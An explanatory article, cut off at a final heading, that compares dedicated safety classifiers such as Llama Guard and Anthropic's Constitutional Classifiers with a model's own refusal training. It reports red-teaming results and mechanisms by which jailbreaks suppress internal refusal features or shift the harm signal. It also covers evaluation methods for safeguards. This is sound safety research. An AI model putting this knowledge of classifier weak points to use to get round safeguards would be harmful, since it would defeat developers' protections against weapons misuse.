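# Dedicated safety classifiers compared with a language model's own alignment training: the claim and the evidence

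## The claim and the two safeguards it compares

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns from an enormous body of human writing, so a model that can explain a tax form can often also explain things its developer does not want it to, such as how to make a weapon. Developers have two main ways of preventing this, and many use both. They can train the model itself to refuse, as part of alignment training. They can also add a safety classifier, a separate automated system that labels a request, an answer or a whole exchange as allowed or not allowed.

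Some researchers and developers claim that a dedicated safety classifier is more reliable than a language model's own alignment training. People mean at least three different things by this, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### How a model learns to refuse

A newly trained model only continues text. Developers then train it further, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the aim of this stage as helpful, honest and harmless output. They show the model example answers and adjust it towards the kind of answer a judge prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the judges are people. In Constitutional AI, according to *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), the developer writes down explicit principles and a model criticises answers against them. Nobody writes a rule for refusing into the network by hand. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*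 (2026) emphasises that the training rewards refusals but does not constrain how the network produces them.

The same network has to be both useful and harmless, and these aims conflict. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three open models of eight to nine billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. No method fully achieved both aims. Before this training, Google's Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 72.1% of the prompts in one test set and refused 0.4% of the harmless prompts. Training on pairs of better and worse answers cut harmful answers to 0.0% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 31.6%. Training on written-out reasoning about safety balanced the two better, with 7.9% harmful answers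 and 0.8% refusals of harmless prompts. But on a larger set of adversarial prompts, the model trained on reasoning gave harmful answers 38.6% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the model trained on pairs of answers.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared versions of the same models with and without alignment training and found most of the difference in the first few words of the answer. A model that starts by refusing tends to keep refusing, and the training had changed the rest of the answer comparatively little.

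Weaknesses like these allow jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a harmful answer past the safeguards. According to *Beyond Routine Compliance*, all jailbreaks keep the same harmful aim while changing its outward form.

### How a safety classifier works

A classifier scores text, and its operator can usually read the score as a probability of harm. If the score exceeds a threshold the operator has picked, the system blocks the exchange or uses a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model. Some classifiers are guard models, which are language models that developers have fine-tuned or prompted only to label text. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known family. Other classifiers are activation probes, which are much smaller. Their input is the guarded model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text.

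A language model is like a supermarket cashier who should serve people quickly and pleasantly but refuse to sell alcohol to minors. The shop can train the cashier better, as alignment training does for the model, or post a guard in the drinks aisle who only checks ages, like a dedicated classifier. Suppose that 100 minors and 2,000 adults try to buy alcohol one day, and the guard stops 90 of the minors and 20 of the adults. The guard's recall, the share of harmful cases caught, is 90%, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases wrongly stopped, is 1%. A borrowed identity card that fools the staff corresponds to a jailbreak, which is universal if it works for whatever the minor wants to buy. A leak occurs when a minor gets past both the guard and the cashier.

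The guard can raise recall by stopping everyone who looks under forty, but this annoys more adults. The share of stops that are mistakes also depends on the mix of customers. With 10 minors and the same 2,000 adults, the guard stops 9 minors and 20 adults, so most of the people turned away have done nothing wrong. Chatbots are usually in that position, since most of their users want nothing harmful.

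### Three versions of the claim

The narrow version is that a classifier is more reliable within its own domain. For example, a classifier for questions about biological weapons would catch more harmful requests than the model's own refusals do, without blocking more harmless ones.

Under the added-protection version of the claim, the classifier only has to stop some harmful requests that the model would have answered. It does not have to be the better safeguard overall. A classifier with a recall of 60% can meet this standard, while one with a recall of 95% can nearly fail it if the requests it misses are the ones the model answers. The recall of each safeguard on its own does not show how often both miss the same request, so joint failure must be measured separately.

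The replacement version goes furthest: with a good enough classifier, a developer could leave out the alignment training.

Within days of ChatGPT's release, Aligned AI published *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (December 2022). In it, the company's co-founders Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman suggested that a "second and fully separate" language model should read every prompt first. Prompts it approved would go on to ChatGPT, and the rest would return an error message. They tried this by instructing a language model to play a suspicious safety engineer. It stopped every jailbreak they tested, though they admitted that the testing was thin. They gave a 95% chance that someone would break this exact approach within a week, and a 70% chance that some variant would be useful for AI systems short of superintelligence. This is the added-protection version, since ChatGPT would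 have kept its own training. However, the evaluator they tested was also ChatGPT, so the same network was judging the prompts in a separate context.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, have something more ambitious in mind. Their checker would be non-agentic: an AI system trained to explain and predict, with no goals of its own. It would work through a proposed answer or action in steps:

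1. It lists the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of them.
3. It rejects the output if that probability exceeds a threshold, which should be stricter where the estimate is uncertain.

In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing language model for the job, though they concede it would not be perfectly reliable. Later, they would train a checker from scratch so that it does not pick up human-like goals by imitating human text. They present the guardrail as an extra layer beyond whatever safety the guarded system already has. The proposal is a research plan without test results.

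Neither proposal amounts to the replacement version. The design closest to it is by Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But*. They leave a general model unchanged for ordinary prompts and use a small classifier to send only flagged prompts to a version of the model with safety training. Most users would then talk to a model without that training, but the design still includes the safety-trained version.

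### Why a classifier might do better

The argument heard most often is that a classifier has one task and no reason to please anybody. Chrabąszcz and colleagues give the best support for it, on a single model, Mistral-7B. Safety training cut its unsafe answers on a set of adversarial prompts from 50% to 3%, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell. Then they asked the original, untrained model merely to label the prompts as safe or unsafe. It recognised 84% of the unsafe ones, although it went on producing unsafe answers when it had to reply to such prompts. The network and its knowledge were the same in both cases, and only the job had changed. (Their conclusion that safety training will always cost performance is more than one small model can carry.)

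A classifier's threshold trades recall against false positives, just as training does. The difference is that the classifier blocks the harmless requests it wrongly flags, while the guarded model answers other harmless requests with its full capability.

Armstrong and Gorman relied on the argument that the checker has a separate context. The guarded model sees a harmful request within a conversation that the user has shaped, while the checker sees it as text to evaluate, under instructions the user did not write. This advantage lasts only as long as the checker can distinguish that text from its instructions, as they noted in a footnote.

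A classifier also has two practical advantages. When someone finds a new jailbreak, retraining a small classifier is quicker than retraining the model. *SafeThinker* (2026) calls training-based alignment resource-intensive, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues want small detectors because they found that an established guard model missed jailbreaks and saw no quick way to fix it. A classifier is easier to test because it scores each input, so an operator can measure recall and false positives before release and tell afterwards which part failed. Alignment training mixes the decision to refuse with everything else the network does, which makes that decision harder to test separately.

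### Why it might not

The replies to Armstrong and Gorman on the forum LessWrong contain most of the objections that people still raise. Beth Barnes, a researcher, soon posted a prompt that got past the evaluator. Gorman answered that the approval was correct because ChatGPT had given nothing dangerous in reply. This is a fair point, since a harmful answer reaches the user only if both safeguards fail. Barnes then posted another prompt that passed the evaluator and got a harmful completion from a GPT model. Another reader tried four harmless requests, including one for the story of Beowulf as a sitcom theme song, and the evaluator rejected all four. Barnes remarked that OpenAI could have been just as cautious by changing the threshold of its own classifier. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI already seemed to run a separate moderation model, and users had been getting around ChatGPT's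 safeguards all week.

Behind these exchanges is a worry that a small checker will miss harmful requests because it understands less than the large model it guards. The results in Chrabąszcz and colleagues partly support this. Llama Guard, which Meta trained solely as a checker, flagged 56% of the unsafe prompts, while plain Mistral recognised 84% of them, so training a model specifically for the task is not enough.

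Context can also mislead a safety classifier. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had a slight tendency to flag a model's intermediate reasoning as unsafe because it discussed a harmful scenario, even when the final answer was a proper refusal. Alignment training can produce fewer false positives than a guard model. *SafeDream* (2026) compared guard models with models that had received extra safety training, counting each refusal as a flag, and one of the safety-trained models had the lowest false positive rate in the comparison. The paper warns that this way of counting favours the safety-trained models, since they rarely refuse harmless conversations.

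Classifiers' narrow scope is mainly a problem if they replace alignment training. A classifier for weapons questions does not catch flattery, deception or bad medical advice. Seb Farquhar, one of the LessWrong readers, warned against thinking of alignment as withholding information that is readily available on the internet. Leaving out the training also removes a layer that helps the other defences. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025), attacks succeeded less often against a safety-trained Llama model than against one without safety training, across all the defences tested.

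### Refusal as a classifier inside the model

Research on the internals of language models suggests that dedicated safety classifiers and a model's own alignment training differ only in degree.

Researchers can average a model's activations on prompts it should refuse, then subtract its average activations on harmless prompts. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and pushing the activations along it makes the model refuse more. Researchers can also use the model's internal state to predict refusals. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a simple linear classifier that does this with high accuracy from the model's final internal state.

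Early work treated refusal as a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven categories of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found them clearly distinct. Typical cosine similarities were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But steering along any of the eleven had almost the same effect. Refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts rose, and the choice of direction mostly changed the manner of refusing. Lowering a classifier's threshold likewise makes it block more of both. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports consistent results, though it covers only two categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the two directions lie about 75 degrees apart, and moderate steering changed the vocabulary of a refusal while the model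 still refused.

The built-in classifier appears to have two parts, one that registers harm and one that triggers the refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found the first mainly at the last word of the user's request and the other at the end of the whole input, after the formatting marks that follow the request. They turned the harm signal into a detector, Latent Guard. Let *h* be the activation at the last word of the request, and let *m₁* and *m₀* be the average activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The score is

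*s(h)* = cos(*h*, *m₁*) − cos(*h*, *m₀*),

averaged over the layers of the network, and the detector flags the request if the score is above zero. Input, score, threshold: it is an activation probe, and the guarded model has already done most of the work.

Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3 on cases the guarded model had got wrong. The figures are the percentages of these cases that each checker labelled correctly.

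| Guarded model | Checker | Harmful requests the model answered | Harmless requests the model refused | One family of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 45.5 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Latent Guard | 93.9 | 100.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 37.3 | 50.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | Latent Guard | 59.3 | 78.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 17.8 |
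| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | Latent Guard | 54.6 | 91.6 | 75.0 |

The models are small and the results are uneven. On Qwen2, the guard model did slightly better on the harmful requests that the model answered, and on another family of jailbreaks it scored 91.4% against 53.5%. Still, a model can often represent a request as harmful internally and answer it anyway, and a probe can use that representation. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, that a small probe on the final layer outperformed Llama Guard 3 on adversarial prompts.

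Alignment training also borrows from dedicated classifiers. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses a trained classifier's refusal probabilities as the signal for the model's own alignment training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* takes a principle usually used to argue for an outside checker and applies it within the network. Its experiments indicate that in many models jailbreaks succeed by suppressing one internal feature, so it proposes training several independent pathways to refusal, any of which can still work when another fails.

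A probe depends on the model's own recognition of harm. Latent Guard does well on jailbreaks that suppress the refusal but leave the model's internal harm signal intact. The family in the last column of the table in some cases shifts the harm signal itself, so that the model internally represents the request as harmless. Latent Guard missed between 25% and 58% of the prompts in this family, while Llama Guard 3, a separate network that reads the text, missed at least 82%.

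## What a fair comparison has to measure

Every figure in that table is based only on cases the guarded model had already got wrong. The two checkers would have got different scores if tested on all harmful requests, and neither set of scores would show how many harmful answers reach users. Anyone comparing safeguards has to choose the requests, thresholds and attackers, and some choices determine the winner before the test starts. A developer's first step in the British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is to write down what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand, and a comparison should start the same way.

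### Recognising harm, refusing and leaking

People often confuse three questions: whether the model recognises harm when asked to judge a request, whether it refuses when asked to help with one, and whether the whole system lets harmful content through. A model can recognise harm and still not refuse. Mistral-7B, for example, labelled most unsafe prompts correctly but answered such prompts anyway.

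Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers only recognition. Guard models and two general-purpose models labelled the same 7,232 prompts as safe or unsafe, and no model had to reply to any of them. If a general model wins such a test, it is a good judge of prompts, but it might still help the people who wrote them. (The firm ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, several of whose guard models took part.)

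A fair comparison also has to measure how many harmful answers a safeguard prevents, since blocking a request doesn't always prevent one. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested several safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak alignment training. One activation probe blocked 89% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. But it reduced the share of attempts that produced harmful answers only from 7% to 3%, because Vicuna rarely gave harmful answers to these requests even without a safeguard.

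A system can keep releasing harmful text even after its classifier has flagged the output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack programme run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In one case the classifier flagged a harmful output, but a programming error let through up to 128 more fragments of text before the answer stopped, so the participant seemed to have broken the system completely.

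To count leaks, a person or a model has to judge the answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model, which refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader judged 167 of those to be harmful. Counting the ungraded responses as safe would have understated the attackers' success by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. The number of attempts also matters, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, drew eight replies to each request and counted the request as answered if at least one reply complied. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, it has a 57% chance of complying at least once in eight independent attempts.

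### Counting joint failures

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, a model without a classifier might answer 500, and a classifier with 95% recall would also miss 500. If the model refuses every request the classifier misses, none get through. If the classifier's misses are independent of the model's answers, it misses 5% of the 500 answered requests, so 25 get through. If it misses exactly the requests the model answers, all 500 get through. The classifier's overall recall is 95% in all three cases, but its recall on the requests the model answers is 100%, 95% and 0%, respectively.

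Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula. Let *m* be the share of harmful requests that the model answers, *c* the share that the classifier misses, and *ρ* the correlation between the two failures. Then

leak rate = *mc* + *ρ*√(*m*(1 − *m*)*c*(1 − *c*)).

With *m* and *c* both at 5%, this comes to 25 + 475*ρ* leaks per 10,000 requests. A correlation of 0.2, which most people would call weak, gives 120 leaks, nearly five times the independent figure. A classifier with only 90% recall, but whose misses are independent of the model's, leaks 50. The classifier with 95% recall leaks more than that once the correlation between its misses and the model's exceeds about 0.053. Ranking classifiers by overall recall can therefore put the worse one first. When Karne measured recall on answered requests directly, seven monitors all did worse there than on refused ones.

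The formula holds only if both safeguards receive the same input. A common shortcut is to attack each safeguard separately and record which harmful goals the attacker achieves against each. Suppose one wording of a request for a harmful recipe gets past the model and a different wording gets past the classifier. Under this method, that counts as a joint failure, even though each safeguard might have blocked the wording that got past the other.

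Some requests are also easier to get answered than others, so different safeguards tend to fail on the same requests for reasons unrelated to the safeguards themselves. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on Vicuna with no safeguard present, and whether a request yielded a harmful answer had a correlation of about 0.62 between the two runs. Pairs of safeguards that they attacked separately had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, excluding pairs with the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. Without the undefended runs, those figures would have looked like good evidence of shared weaknesses. Safety engineers found the same problem with redundant components long ago.

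A tester also has to measure the safeguards working together. Wherever Alotaibi and Ahmed had enough data to tell, the full set let through more harmful content than the separate measurements implied. It also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

### The same scope and the same false positive rate

A fair comparison should test a classifier on the harms its developers built it to detect. Google advertises its guard model, ShieldGemma, as covering four categories of harm. Artificial Analysis gave it one broad guideline that covered more than those four, so a poor score might reflect the wider task. A test containing only weapons questions can favour a weapons classifier, because alignment training also has to address fraud, self-harm and other harms. Such a test is fair for the narrow version of the claim, as long as the result is applied only to weapons.

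A fair comparison has to match false positive rates, because any classifier reaches 100% recall if its threshold is strict enough. A trained language model has no threshold to adjust, so the simplest solution is to measure what share of a set of harmless prompts it refuses, then set the classifier to flag the same share of those prompts. Few tests do this. In the attack programme that Sharma and colleagues describe, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a system that strict ought to stop many attacks.

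Even monitors with the same false-positive rate on one set of harmless prompts can have different rates on another. Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection.

### When harmful requests are rare

Harmful requests make up a far larger share of test sets than of the traffic most chatbots receive. Suppose a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and a million requests come in. The table gives the results for different shares of harmful requests.

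| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 66,500 | 9,300 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 99% |

The top row roughly matches ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demo and one of the sets Artificial Analysis used. The other two rows are assumptions, but plausible ones for a narrow danger such as biological weapons. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is harmful, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for even half the flags to be correct.

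How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. A refused answer is an annoyance, and a 1% false positive rate means that 1% of harmless users are refused, however rare the harm is. Closing accounts is more serious. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that bans users only after repeated suspicious requests and a warning, and has a person review the worst cases before anyone calls the authorities. A developer needs at least precautions like these if its flags resemble those in the lower rows.

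Base rates also distort F1, a popular summary score and the headline figure in the Artificial Analysis comparison. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. The classifier in the table has an F1 of 97% on a test set where 44% of the prompts are harmful, 91% where 7% are, and 16% where 1 in 1,000 are. Recall and the false positive rate don't shift with the share of harmful prompts in this way, so a fair comparison should report those two separately.

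### Attacks chosen for beating the model

Testing two safeguards only on attacks selected because they beat one of them biases the comparison toward the other. Suppose a model's alignment training and a classifier each stop 90% of 1,000 attacks, independently of each other. If a researcher collects the 100 attacks that beat the model and tests the system with and without the classifier, the model stops none of them and the classifier stops 90, so the classifier looks far better even though the two are equally good. If the researcher had instead collected the 100 attacks that beat the classifier, the model would have stopped 90 of them.

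Collections of published jailbreaks overrepresent prompts that beat safety-trained models, since people tend to publish a jailbreak because it beat one. Filtering can add to this bias. Sharma and colleagues built an automated test partly from published jailbreaks and removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The safety-trained model gave harmful answers to 86% of the remaining prompts. They also sampled prompts from people who had been attacking a system with classifiers. On those, the safety-trained model gave harmful answers to only about 14%, and the helpful-only model to only 16%, probably because the attackers had distorted their questions to get past the classifiers. The two tests used different versions of the model and different topics, so the gap can't be attributed to selection alone, but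 neither figure is a general failure rate for alignment training.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used one language model to filter the easy questions out of ordinary comprehension tests, then tested 18 models on the rest. All the models scored lower, but scores fell most for those built on the same base as the filter, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. By analogy, a set of attacks selected for beating a Llama model would probably also handicap Llama Guard, because Meta built it from a Llama model. The filtering also left too many questions whose correct label human annotators disagreed about. With harmful requests, these would be the borderline ones, where an apparent miss may only reflect a difference of opinion.

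Attacks selected because they beat the model are the right ones for testing whether a classifier adds protection. If the classifier stops 90 out of 100 of them, its recall on answered requests is 90%. That result doesn't show that the classifier is the stronger safeguard, or that it will still stop 90% once attackers know it is there.

### Attackers who adapt

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper about image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who knows how it works. A fair comparison needs adaptive attacks against both the safety classifier and the alignment training. If attackers have had years to practise on alignment training but only an afternoon with the classifier, the classifier may score better only because they have had less time to learn how to beat it.

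A fair comparison also has to include more than one type of attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a simple filter blocked every prompt from one family of attacks and none of the 100 prompts from another. Their guard model was much more consistent, but attackers still got harmful answers past it in 3% of attempts with one method and 19% with another, even though the second method had about a thirtieth of the search budget.

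A fair comparison requires attackers to put equal effort into each system, which is hard to arrange. Alotaibi and Ahmed started their attacks on each safeguard from prompts that had already worked on the bare model, then searched further. This is realistic, but it means more effort goes into attacking the defended system. In one case the attacker succeeded 75% of the time with a safeguard and 74% without, and they warn against concluding that the safeguard helped the attacker. To compare a classifier with alignment training, testers would need three groups with the same time, knowledge and feedback: one attacking the trained model alone, one attacking a helpful-only model behind the classifier, and one attacking the trained model behind the classifier.

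The test data should also be unfamiliar to both safeguards. Sharma and colleagues held back 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from their classifiers' training data. All the attempts pursued the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test covers new techniques but a familiar subject. Tests of alignment training need the same check, since a general model's training data may have included a public test set.

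### What zero successes can establish

Suppose a tester makes *n* attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt independently has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. To show that a system leaks less than the 25 in 10,000 of the earlier example, a tester would need about 1,200 attempts with no leaks. The attempts have to be drawn at random from the requests that matter, and the bound applies only to those requests.

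Hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, are not a valid *n* for this formula. For example, the title of the report by Sharma and colleagues mentions thousands of hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Using *n* = 3,000 would give a bound of 0.1%, but that bound would be invalid.

The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against what participants reported. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. About 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, all aimed at the same ten questions, and no report got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The hours don't give the number of attempts, and one person's attempts are hardly independent when each builds on the last. More importantly, the success rate *p* isn't fixed. It can jump from near zero to near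 one once someone discovers a universal jailbreak, because they can use it repeatedly. No comparable group spent the same hours attacking the model without its classifiers, so the result applies to the whole system and doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed.

Red-teaming is better at measuring effort. Clymer and colleagues propose that experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer then works through the set, and the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled, giving partial credit for partly useful answers. The red-teamers should be more competent on average than the misusers the developer expects, and have at least equal resources. If the developer plotted these curves for the model alone and for the model with a classifier, the gap between them would show how much time the classifier adds to an attack. This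 gap is a usable measure of added protection, and it doesn't require proof that a successful attack is impossible.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the red team should be separate from the people who build the safeguards, since builders may miss the same weaknesses in testing that they missed in design. It also recommends giving red-teamers extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than they do. The weak point is converting the difficulty of an attack into an estimate of risk, which the paper acknowledges needs more research. Clymer and colleagues propose doing this with a model of how long novices will keep trying, but some of the model's inputs come from expert surveys, and their example developer is hypothetical.

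## One model tested with and without classifiers: Anthropic's experiments and the UK institute's tests

The most direct way to measure what a classifier adds is to run the same attacks on the same model with and without it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that block information useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had also tried to improve the alignment training by fine-tuning a model to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but they report that the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They call these experiments preliminary and give no figures, so the result is weak evidence against alignment training in general.

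### From written rules to two classifiers

The process starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary English of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. Sharma and colleagues give the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Their published constitution for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most dangerous chemicals, and with evading the controls on them. The list of harmless content, which the classifier should allow, is much longer. It covers harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking, and other harmless requests, such as writing a film review. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because the classifier's only job is to block help with chemical weapons. Those requests are left to the model's own training.

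Including permitted content in the training improved robustness by over 40% in one test, with the false positive rate held within limits. A classifier that can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a lenient threshold to avoid blocking students, so it misses more attacks.

Next, a helpful-only model writes requests and answers for every category in the constitution, and another language model removes any accidental refusals. A developer that adds a rule can generate training examples for it without waiting for users to break it. The researchers then augment the examples by rewriting each one in many ways that keep its meaning. They translate it, paraphrase it or recast it in the style of known jailbreaks, and they combine these changes. More kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers more robust. The researchers also add many harmless conversations, which they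 bought from contractors instead of taking from users.

The researchers use this data to train two classifiers. The input classifier is a language model that receives the user's prompt inside a template describing the task and predicts the verdict as the next words. The researchers also train it to block any attempt to agree on a code with the guarded model, whatever the code is for, because the second classifier receives only the answer and might fail to interpret a coded one.

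That second one, the output classifier, works while the guarded model is still writing. After every fragment of text it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Let *z_t* be the classifier's raw score at fragment *t*, and let σ be the function that converts a score to a probability. The training uses

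*p_t* = (1 − *ω*) σ(*z_t*) + *ω* max_{*s* ≤ *t*} σ(*z_s*),

with *ω* rising from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of the training. At first the classifier learns from each fragment separately, which keeps the training stable. By the end, its estimate is the highest one it has made so far. This matches how the system uses it, since a decision to stop can't be taken back. Stopping too late is a danger with this design, but a small one: in a check on 10,000 attacks, the user had already received harmful text before the cut in 117 cases.

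During development, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from three versions of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku: the raw version that only continues text, a version with alignment training and a helpful-only version. The raw version made the best classifiers. They suspect that alignment training leaves a model with broad ideas of harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, which make a narrow definition harder to learn. If so, a developer who wants a precise classifier should not start from a model that already refuses well.

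### What the prototype's attackers achieved

People attacked the prototype version for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Both classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded the same model. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, told participants how the system was built and let them resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed.

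Participants did get harmful information out of the model. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. When the graders required as much detail as the unrestricted model, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so different questions could have produced much better or worse results.

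Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the best-scoring answers exploited weaknesses in the grading and were less useful than their scores suggest. They also note that well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers, did not appear in the successful reports. This is some evidence that the classifiers made a difference, though the high refusal rate probably accounts for part of that difference.

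How much a partial answer helps an attacker is harder to estimate. The researchers offer a toy model of a project with many steps, all of which must succeed. An attacker with a helpful-only model completes each step with a probability of 95%. For the guarded model, they assume from the best participant's results a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one, with which the attacker completes the step only half the time. The probability per step is then

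0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%.

That is a modest loss on one step, but over 50 steps the researchers calculate that the chance of success falls by a median factor of about 100,000. The result depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent and nobody can retry a failed one. The researchers concede that a real novice could recover from some errors by asking further questions, and they present the calculation as an illustration.

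### From 86% to 4.4%

With the previous classifiers, the chatbot refused 44% of its traffic, too much for a commercial product. For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the part of the constitution that describes permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. They restricted the scope to chemical weapons and used the classifiers to guard the newer, October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against the model alone and against the guarded model. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that got a harmful answer from 86% to 4.4%.

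The two baselines, 86% and about 14%, are consistent when each is compared with the helpful-only model. The 86% reflects how the prompts were filtered, since a helpful-only model would fail on about 100% of them by construction. The model without classifiers failed only about 14% of the time on a random tenth of the prompts from the prototype's attackers.

| Share of prompts that got a harmful answer | Synthetic jailbreaks | Prompts from the prototype's attackers |
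|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 100%, because of the filter | about 16% |
| Model with alignment training | 86% | about 14% |
| The same model with input and output classifiers | 4.4% | 0.5% |

In both columns, alignment training prevented only about one in seven or eight of the harmful answers that a helpful-only model gave. The classifiers then stopped about 95% of the rest in the first column and 96% in the second. So the filter alone doesn't explain why alignment training did poorly against working jailbreaks.

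The agreement is only approximate. The 14% and 16% are rounded, and the second column uses the over-cautious prototype. The improved method did better on the same prompts while refusing about 1.74% of production traffic, but nobody had been attacking that version. In the synthetic test, graders counted an answer as harmful if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, while the other test required half the detail. The researchers picked the thresholds that caught the most prompts in their own jailbreak collection, within limits on false positives, which may make the 4.4% look better than it should.

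Even with these reservations, a drop of this size is strong evidence for the added-protection version of the claim in one narrow domain. On the attackers' prompts, the input classifier alone cut the success rate from 14% to 2%, and the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. But the researchers tested the classifiers only with the safety-trained model, not the helpful-only one, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer left out the alignment training.

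Training a classifier for the task mattered more than its size. Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Haiku classifiers with three they made by prompting the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the text, in one case with 32 worked examples. The Haiku classifiers let fewer jailbreaks through than any of the three, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run.

The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for chemistry. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a broad exam-style test but 26% of those in GPQA, a set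 of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of these at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones lack the chemistry knowledge needed to recognise when a hard question is harmless.

### The public challenge

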